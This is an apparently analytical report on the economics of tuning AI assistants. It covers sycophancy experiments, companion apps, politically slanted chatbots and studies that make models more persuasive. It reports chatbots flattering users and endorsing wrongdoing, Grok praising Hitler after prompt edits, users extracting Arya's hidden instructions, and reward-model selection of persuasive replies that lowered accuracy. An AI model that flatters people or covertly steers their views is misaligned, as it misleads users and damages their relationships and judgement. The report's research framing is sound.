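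They then looked at whether the market was likely to supply more flattery. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later decision. For a random 1% of participants, that answer determined which chatbot they got. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally statistically significant. They give firms no reason to add flattery and little reason to remove it. Participants more clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, by about five percentage points, without knowing which they were using.

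Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with others on the market by sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing arguments on average. But none was as sycophantic as the version of their chatbot prompted to flatter, and sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024.

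That survey covers models as their developers supply them, so it can't show how people modify them afterwards. The experiment shows that a model is easy to change, since one added instruction raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%.

### Trust in a chatbot that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger preference for flattery when people asked about their own behaviour. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

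In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

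Participants also rated the flattering AI's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In a related experiment with invented conflicts, participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but the flattery influenced both groups equally.

Many participants described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective. The earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that they did so about as often as participants who talked to the disapproving chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that people recognise flattery and discount it. They may discount it when a chatbot supports their choice of investment, but not when it says they were right to be angry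 with their sister.

### Three weeks of flattery

Both of those experiments used short conversations, but one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lasted three weeks. In that study, 1,364 US adults either had no chatbot or were asked to hold 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The conversations were about personal matters in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

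People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with others, and the type of chatbot made no difference to their emotional well-being.

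The drop in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory. Their analysis suggests that the drop came from participants comparing the chatbot with the people around them. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot, which may have made those people seem less understanding.

In another of the five studies, 500 people talked briefly with all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

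### Why the studies disagree

The three teams used different comparisons, which explains much of the disagreement about what users want.

| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 30 economic and social decisions | A real conflict with another person | Personal dilemmas |
| Flattering chatbot compared with | An ordinary chatbot, already somewhat flattering | A chatbot told to disapprove | A neutral chatbot and a challenging one |
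| Exposure | About three minutes per decision | Eight turns | Up to three weeks |
| Main outcomes | Final choices | Sense of being right, willingness to make amends | Advice-seeking, satisfaction with social life |
| Users preferred | The ordinary chatbot, by a little | The flattering chatbot | The flattering chatbot |

The comparison in Cheng and colleagues' live chat was the starkest. They instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people enjoy being condemned, so the result doesn't show that users want more flattery than an ordinary assistant provides. The team acknowledged that they had no neutral comparison, and explained that people often read neutral answers as mild approval.

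Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot by using a second model to strip out validating language, so it was less warm than most commercial assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary level of flattery with a higher one. Together, the results suggest that people like some support, that ordinary assistants already supply about as much as the average user wants, and that more brings no further gain. This is still a hypothesis, because no one has tested the whole range of flattery on the same people and the same subject.

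The choice of comparison also affects how harmful flattery looks. Cheng and colleagues' results could mean that the flattering chatbot made people more stubborn, that the disapproving one made them more apologetic, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues checked this with another 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than users of the neutral one. The disapproving chatbot may therefore account for a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

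The topic of conversation probably matters too. A person deciding how to split $3 has little pride at stake and can learn something from an argument for the other side. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side's account and has few facts to add. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved. Their participants were also less interested in discussing moral decisions with the chatbot than in getting help with decisions that were complex or had a correct answer.

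Some users may also want something different from the average. Suppose 80% of users slightly dislike extra flattery and 20% love it. A company with one assistant for everyone would lose by adding it. A company that can add a second persona for $44 can offer flattery to the 20% without changing the assistant for everyone else. Cheap tuning makes such groups worth serving even when the market as a whole isn't moving towards flattery.

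### What competition can guarantee

If each group can have its own persona, competition might give everyone an assistant that serves them well. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved that this can happen even when no provider shares any user's goals. In their model, AI providers first commit to how their assistants will converse. Each user then picks the provider that serves them best, talks to its assistant, and takes an action, such as buying a particular drug. Providers care which action the user takes.

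The result depends on an assumption called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts. First, a provider's interests must split into a separate piece for each user, so that it can win over one without affecting what it gains from another. Second, each user's interests must be roughly a weighted sum of the providers' pieces, with no negative weights:

$$u_i(a_i, y) \approx \sum_j w_{j,i}\, F_{j,i}(a_i, y) + c_i$$

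$u_i$ is how much user $i$ values taking action $a_i$ when the facts are $y$, $F_{j,i}$ is how much provider $j$ values that action, $w_{j,i}$ is a weight of zero or more, and $c_i$ is a constant. Suppose a patient wants a treatment that is both effective and cheap. One provider profits when patients choose effective treatments, and another when they choose cheap ones. Neither provider shares the patient's goal, but their combined goals include both effectiveness and low cost.

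Under this assumption, every user does almost as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information all the relevant providers share. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own assistant.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the patient is getting a worse deal than that. Either provider could then offer the ideal assistant to this patient alone, and the patient would switch. If neither provider wants to do so, the switch must not benefit either of them. But the patient's interests are a weighted sum of theirs, so the switch can't benefit the patient either, which contradicts that assumption.

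The argument depends on personalization. Collina and colleagues show that competition can fail completely when every user gets the same assistant. In their example, each of two providers would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other user uninformed. Since neither provider can inform one user without informing both, the market can settle on two assistants that reveal nothing.

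The team also tested the assumption on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of the models' answers matched each group's opinions better as the number of models grew. However, the test measured the models' opinions rather than their developers' profit motives, so it provides little evidence about whether real companies meet the assumption.

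The model's main limitation for flattery is its assumption that users know what is good for them and pick the provider that delivers the most of it. Under the theorem, someone who wants support for a decision they will regret is guaranteed an assistant that is good at supporting it. The guarantee is based on what users prefer, so it doesn't protect interests that their preferences overlook. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most people chose the chatbot that made them feel understood, but people who used it for three weeks ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

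The assumption also looks doubtful when every provider has the same incentive. If all companion apps profit from time spent, each provider's piece will favor keeping the user talking. A weighted sum of those pieces with no negative weights won't include the user's interest in logging off and calling a friend.

### Companion and role-play apps

A companion app offers a persona to talk to as a friend or partner, and a role-play app offers fictional characters. On Character.AI, the best-known of these services, users write characters. A user who wants an adoring character can write one in a few sentences or find one that someone else has made, without any company having to tune a model towards flattery.

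Many young people already confide in chatbots, and not only in companion apps. Nearly a third of US teenagers say they have talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research finding that 12% of US teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turned to chatbots for personal support.

In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects were no stronger among participants with weaker social networks, who might seem the most vulnerable to a flattering companion. Participants were assigned a chatbot, however, and people who seek out a companion app may respond differently.

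An app that shows advertisements earns more when people talk for longer, but an app with a flat subscription earns the same and pays for every extra reply. At about $0.00025 per reply, the price estimated earlier for a shared host, a user who receives 100 replies a day costs the app $0.75 a month. Assuming a $10 monthly subscription, that leaves $9.25.

For a subscription app, what matters more is how long people keep paying. If a fraction $q$ of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for $1/q$ months and brings in

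$$\frac{\$9.25}{q}$$

If 20% of subscribers cancel each month, each subscriber is worth about $46. If a more agreeable persona cut the rate to 15%, each would be worth about $62. Across 10,000 subscribers, that would add about $154,000, while the persona costs $44 to train. Doubling the replies to 200 a day would break even if it reduced monthly cancellations only slightly, from 20% to 18.4%.

Companion apps have a strong incentive to flatter users if flattery keeps them subscribed, but the evidence that it does is thin. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, after a comparison with a disapproving chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout rates between the types of chatbot, but they paid participants a bonus for finishing. Companion app companies could answer the question from their own cancellation records.

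Legal claims could also cancel the gain. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute public concern about sycophancy partly to a lawsuit, reported by NBC News in 2024, that claimed Character.AI was responsible for a teenager's suicide. One such claim could cost a small operator more than the $154,000 in the example, and laws aimed at companion chatbots may raise costs further.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are compatible with demand for companion apps. Participants in their experiment wanted help with a decision, and flattery left less room for useful information. People who use companion apps may not be deciding anything and may come for the warmth. They also choose to use these apps, whereas the experiment randomly assigned chatbots to a broad sample of adults. Even if most people are indifferent to extra flattery, a minority may pay for it every month, as some GPT-4o users did.

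## Who can build a politically slanted assistant, and is there demand for one?

Anyone who can write a system prompt can build a slanted assistant, meaning one that systematically leans toward one political or ideological side. By 2023, an individual could also afford to tune one. The evidence of demand is mixed. Some people will pay for an assistant that flatters them, and some may also want one that shares their politics. People who must choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning assistant mostly pick their own side's, but in a survey of 10,000 Americans, respondents liked neutral answers best.

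### Measuring slant

A simple way to measure slant is to ask a model many political questions and count the answers that argue only for the left, only for the right, or for both. If $L$ and $R$ are the shares of answers that argue for one side only, then

$$\text{slant} = R - L, \qquad \text{one-sidedness} = R + L$$

A negative slant means a lean to the left. Schaul (2026) scored answers this way for the Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, using more than two dozen questions and limiting each answer to 30 words. The model behind ChatGPT leaned furthest left, giving only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The first three columns below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the last two are calculated from the formulas.

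| | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Slant | One-sidedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% | −63 | 77 |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | −47 | 53 |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% | −43 | 43 |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% | −7 | 73 |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% | −7 | 7 |

Grok and Gemini have the same slant, but Gemini almost always gave both sides, while Grok took a side in nearly three-quarters of its answers and happened to split those answers fairly evenly between the two sides.

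An average can also hide differences between users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who differed only in the political identity they revealed. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without adopting their views.

Some political questions have a correct answer, so a one-sided answer is not always slanted, and a good test scores accuracy separately from bias. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (News Times, 2026) reports that Forum AI did this with more than 3,100 news questions. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Grok made at least one factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, compared with 36% for the four chatbots together.

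### Why quizzes and written answers disagree

Many studies instead use questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which asks how strongly the respondent agrees with 62 statements and converts the replies into an economic and a social score. Most of these studies place the major chatbots on the libertarian left. But *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that the scores change substantially with the answer format. After one team corrected for the order of the options, some models' answers looked random.

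Models may also agree with a statement regardless of what it claims, a tendency called acquiescence. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected written answers as well as multiple-choice ones partly for this reason. If 35 of a quiz's 62 statements express left-wing views and the other 27 express right-wing ones, a model that agrees with everything will score eight points to the left, even though its answers reflect no consistent position.

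Quizzes also force a choice. When chatbots declined to answer, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* repeated the instruction to pick an option, up to five times, and most chatbots complied. Answers given under this pressure may differ from a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) avoids this problem by letting models write freely and using software to detect the stance of the text.

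Asking a model to describe its own politics doesn't reveal much about its slant. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models told to act as centrists answered much as they did by default, although their answers to individual statements placed them on the libertarian left.

Written answers are closer to normal use, but they depend on the test's instructions. Anthropic told Schaul that Claude usually has more than 30 words in which to give context, and OpenAI and Google couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes the company's own test based on realistic conversations, but Brookings points out that outsiders can't repeat it.

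### One researcher and $300

David Rozado built the best-known early example of a politically slanted assistant to show how cheaply one person could change a model's politics. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) reports that 14 of 15 political tests had classed ChatGPT as left-leaning. Rozado then used OpenAI's tuning service to train a related model on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. Another model rephrased this material to produce more examples, 5,282 in all according to a passage quoted in *The Crazy Years*.

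Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to build RightWingGPT, including trial runs and tests. The model leaned right on tests he had kept out of the training data, and the people he invited to try it agreed that it did. He couldn't afford to host it for the public.

Training costs even less now. If each example has 250 tokens, one pass through Rozado's data would cost about 58 cents at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B. The answers don't have to be handwritten. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes a team that made models lean left with data from political discussions on Reddit and lean right with data from Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

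Developers can build a politically slanted assistant without training a model. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker on GPT-5.1. They gave each one a system prompt describing its ideology and restricted its web searches mostly to outlets on its side. The searches cost about $0.48 per person. Most participants recognised the lean. The restrictions may have reduced accuracy, since the right-leaning version labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly and the left-leaning one 88% to 91%.

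### Assistants from partisan platforms

Small conservative companies have tried several ways to build a politically slanted assistant. In 2023, the makers of the TUSK web browser released GIPPR, named after Ronald Reagan. Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* describes it as a modified assistant running on ChatGPT.

Gab, a right-wing social network with five employees, offers a model called Arya. Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, says there is no public information about how Gab trained its AI. At least some of Arya's slant in 2024 came from a prompt. Users got Arya to list its instructions, which told it to believe, among other things, that climate change is a scam.

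In Brookings' tests, Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot stayed neutral or declined to answer. But it changed its answer between repeated attempts on 42.5% of questions, and it sometimes scrambled its words, as in "agreeStrongly".

Schaul's test found the opposite lean, with half of Arya's answers giving only left-leaning arguments. Schaul reached the models through their developers' programming interfaces and supplied a separate system prompt, which may explain the difference. If Gab puts Arya's politics mainly in its own prompt, the test may have measured the underlying model. Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests.

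Truth Social took a different approach with its assistant, Truth Search, which runs on the AI search engine Perplexity, according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*. Restricting the assistant's sources changed its citations much more than its answers. Brookings found that it cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets, often in articles that had little to do with the question, but still scored on the left in both quizzes.

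The most expensive project came from Mike Adams, who promotes alternative medicine and conspiracy theories. Vice's *AI chatbots are being programmed to spread conspiracy theories* describes his Neo-LLM as a custom-trained model meant to persuade people, including parents who are unsure about vaccines. Adams said a later model took about $2 million and two years of his time. He assembled a large library of books and web pages for it, whereas Rozado needed only a few hundred original answers.

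The New York Post, a conservative tabloid, launched a chatbot in August 2026 as part of a news service called Hamilton. According to Axios' *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot is meant to help readers find articles and get personalised recommendations. Only the tests used on other assistants could show whether its answers favour one side, since a publisher's politics don't prove that its chatbot is slanted.

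### Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1

In early 2025 Perplexity retuned R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to remove what it called Chinese Communist Party censorship. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

Perplexity's staff had experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. They trained a classifier to recognise those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let the company train on their questions. Finding accurate answers with convincing reasoning for these prompts was one of the hardest steps. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company didn't reveal exactly where those answers came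 from. The company also didn't publish the cost.

When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan, eWeek reports. The new version gave a financial analysis and a warning that China might retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks.

Perplexity calls its *R1 1776* model unbiased. The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and judge models to estimate how often it dodged a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. That is a good test of censorship, but a model can answer every question directly and still favour one government. Without knowing where the new answers came from, outsiders can't tell whether Perplexity removed a slant or replaced it with a milder one in the other direction.

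### Changing Grok's instructions

xAI owns both Grok and the social network X, so it can change the politics of a widely used assistant simply by editing a prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing Grok's instructions.

In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", according to the Antisemitism Research Center, part of an advocacy group. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

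Elon Musk, who controls xAI, also intervened over individual answers. Brookings reports that Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation when asked in July. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low fertility rates instead. The New York Times compared Grok's May and July versions and found that more than half of the answers it tested had moved to the right.

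A new instruction costs almost nothing, but its effects are hard to predict. Roose writes in *The chat-bot culture wars are here* that AI systems "don't always listen". Grok moved right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a later study of ten polarising statements, which found that Grok's written arguments were close to those of its main rivals.

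### When a government is the maker

The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. Grok and Google's Gemini were used to develop it, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). On its first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump by saying that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election.

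A day later, the chatbot answered the same question by saying it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". Legum calls this censorship. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings, and that the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim about record inflation under Joe Biden.

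Refusing to answer can be a form of slant if the refusals protect one side. That is a fair criticism of the original DeepSeek R1, whose refusals followed the Chinese government's list of forbidden subjects. The evidence of slant in the America.gov chatbot is weaker, because it stopped answering one question that embarrassed the president but kept answering another. A proper test would ask it many questions whose official answers embarrass one party or the other, and compare how often it refuses in each case.

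### The economics of slanted news

Economists have studied a similar problem with newspapers. In *The Market for News* (2005), Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers dislike distortion but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. If the facts point to $d$, a reader believes $b$, and the paper shifts its report by $s$, the reader's dissatisfaction is

$$\chi s^2 + \varphi\,(d + s - b)^2$$

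where $\chi$ is the reader's dislike of distortion and $\varphi$ their dislike of being contradicted. The slant that bothers the reader least is

$$s = \frac{\varphi}{\chi + \varphi}\,(b - d)$$

Suppose a policy created no jobs, but a supporter believes it created 10,000. If the supporter dislikes inaccurate reporting as much as reporting that contradicts their beliefs, the newspaper that suits them best will report 5,000 jobs.

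Competition can make slant worse. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, a monopoly newspaper serving all of them aims at the middle. Two rival newspapers aim at −15 and 15, further out than any reader. Each would gain readers by moving inward, but moving apart reduces the pressure to cut prices, so both earn more.

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) compared the language of newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, and these preferences explained about a fifth of the differences in slant, far more than ownership did.

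More competition doesn't always mean more slant. *AI's Political Architecture* cites work by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin on an earlier period when competition encouraged newspapers to establish neutral facts.

### Why assistants may differ from newspapers

Unlike a newspaper, an assistant can give each user a different answer. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked about other topics. Its answers changed to suit the politics those statements implied. A company with one flexible model can therefore serve both sides of the market, and its users could split into political camps while using the same product.

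People also use assistants for many things besides politics. Suppose a general assistant scores 8 out of 10 on ordinary tasks and 5 on politics in the eyes of a committed partisan, while a slanted assistant scores 6 and 10. If politics makes up a share $w$ of that person's use, they will prefer the slanted one only when

$$6(1-w) + 10w > 8(1-w) + 5w$$

which requires politics to be more than 29% of their use. If the slanted assistant scored 7.5 on ordinary tasks, 9% would be enough. Cheap tuning helps partisan makers mainly in this way, because they can start from a strong open-weight model and lose little of its general ability.

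Hidden slant is also easier to maintain in an assistant than in a newspaper, because critics can read the newspaper but few people see an assistant's private conversations with others. However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) notes that users may leave once they detect the slant.

The finding about newspaper owners may not carry over to AI assistants either. A newspaper that depends on its readers' money can't ignore their tastes for long, but Grok has a wealthy owner who corrected its answers in public, and America.gov doesn't need to sell subscriptions. In both cases the owner's preferences could matter more than the users'.

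### What people choose

A study by He and colleagues offers the most direct evidence that people prefer their own side's assistant. It let a representative sample of 293 US adults choose between the two fact-checkers after showing them examples of the outlets each would use, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones or Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning version, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

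The experiment offered no neutral option, so it can't show whether people want slant or merely prefer their own side's slant to the other side's. Participants may also have been choosing between familiar news brands. The high share of moderates who picked the left-leaning version suggests that many trusted its outlets more.

Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked 10,000 Americans to judge answers from AI models, including neutral ones. Supporters of both parties preferred the neutral answers, even to ones that matched their own side. This result favors assistants that behave like Gemini. But Hall warns in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that people may endorse neutrality when they stop to think and still enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them.

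Behaviour on X partly fits that warning. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed 1.67 million fact-check requests that users there sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Requests to Grok came much more often from Republicans than from Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both were available on the same site, so the difference probably reflects what each brand stands for. It doesn't show that either group wanted distorted answers.

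Few people seem willing to pay for a partisan assistant. Gab AI's *Form C-AR* (2026) reports revenue of $1.73 million for 2025, down 10% from the year before, and a small loss. Those figures cover the whole company, including its social network. Even if all the revenue had come from subscriptions to its assistant, Arya, at an assumed $20 a month, Gab would have had only about 7,200 subscribers.

The market for political answers is also still small. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of US adults said they often got news from chatbots and 7% said they sometimes did. Most partisan products so far have come from the right, even though liberals were more loyal to their own side's fact-checker. Liberals may have less reason to look for a partisan assistant, because the general assistants they already use tend to lean their way.

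## How much persuasive power does cheap tuning add?

A slanted assistant has more political influence if it can persuade people who disagree with it. In the largest experiment on this question, a reward model trained on conversations with people made a small open-weight model about 50% more persuasive, as persuasive as a much larger OpenAI model. An instruction to argue with facts and evidence helped about as much as the reward model did on average. But few people discuss politics with a chatbot in everyday use, and neither method makes such conversations more common.

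### How the experiment measured persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The studies covered 19 language models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and tax.

Each participant rated a position on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for that position, and rated the position again. Participants could leave after two turns and still receive their full fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

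The team measured persuasion as the gap between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 9 points therefore means that average agreement was 9 points higher than the control group's on the 100-point scale, not that 9% of people changed sides.

A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 41% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

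### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The team tried two ways of making the 8-billion and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 more persuasive. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The other method used a reward model. The team used OpenAI's tuning service to train a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, so that it could predict from a conversation so far how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect:

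$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_{k}\}} \hat{r}(h, y)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's prediction and $k$ is the number of candidate replies. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the highest of 12 averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 about 1.9. The gain therefore depends more on how much the predictions vary than on the number of replies.

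This method raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, had an effect of 8.6 points.

However, the 9-point system left the small Llama model's weights unchanged and used a tuned GPT-4o to judge every reply before it went out. The study didn't test whether a small open-weight reward model would choose replies as well. Anyone who wants to repeat the method may have to test this, because OpenAI is closing its tuning service.

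### Tuning, prompting, size and personal data

The table shows how many points each change added. The starting effects come partly from the *Science* version of the study, where Hackenburg and colleagues gave a baseline for each comparison.

| Change | Starting effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own retraining of GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, with the two Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
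| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing for pretraining | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward model, with closed models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The reward model and the prompt gave equal gains, but the prompt needed no training data. The reward model produced smaller gains in closed models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter. Personal data, a prominent part of public fears about AI persuasion, made the smallest difference.

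Gains in persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. The team used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Of all the claims, 81% were accurate. The facts-and-evidence prompt increased the number of claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but reduced the accurate share from 78% to 62%. The reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

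Falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling the largest Llama to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 of its 2.3-point gain. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps a better choice of arguments.

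Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, tuning and personal data moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate.

### Can simulated listeners replace people?

Training a persona no longer requires human labels, but this method of training for persuasion used 56,283 of them, each measuring how far a person's opinion had moved. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives a survey platform price of $2.39 per conversation. At that price, collecting the labels would cost about $135,000, roughly 3,000 times the $44 cost of a persona.

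Persuasion is harder to label synthetically than warmth or sarcasm. A judge model can detect sarcasm from the text, but whether an argument persuades depends on who reads it. Developers who want to avoid human data therefore need a second model to simulate the reader.

Several teams have trained models to persuade simulated listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained by having it try to persuade a larger Llama model. It became better at persuading that model and listeners from two other model families, but remained less persuasive than leading models. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses simulated listeners because human persuasion data is expensive and covers too few situations. Its reward includes a penalty when a listener agrees and then withdraws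 its agreement.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) comes closest to replacing the human ratings. After each turn, its software reads the simulated listener's beliefs from the probabilities the listener assigns to possible answers, and rewards the persuader for any shift in those beliefs. The trained persuader was also effective on listener models it hadn't been trained with.

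Success with simulated listeners doesn't show that a model can persuade people. The best evidence on real customers comes from *MADS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes models trained at the Chinese technology company Baidu on invented sales conversations. The simulated customers had different star signs and personality types. In live insurance sales, the share of people who bought rose from 1.83% to 2.24%. But the new system also replaced a text model and speech synthesiser with a single audio model, so the synthetic data may not explain the whole increase.

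None of this work shows that simulated listeners can improve political persuasion as much as Hackenburg and colleagues' human data did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still treats such human data as sensitive. Under its policy, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), partly because transcripts labelled with changes in opinion could be used to train persuasive models.

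### Prompted models against expert persuaders

The 2026 study compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations about UK policy and charitable giving. On policy, the models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

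The team prompted leading models to provide information, without training them further for persuasion. These models reached 13 points, compared with 9 for the small Llama with its reward model, although the two studies used different issues. For anyone with access to a leading model, prompting it therefore looks more effective than training a small one to persuade. Tuning matters more to people whose requests a closed model would refuse, or who want to hide their work from the model's developer.

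Speed explains much of the advantage over people. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team limited the models to human length and speed, they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Small models also write quickly, so this advantage doesn't require a leading model.

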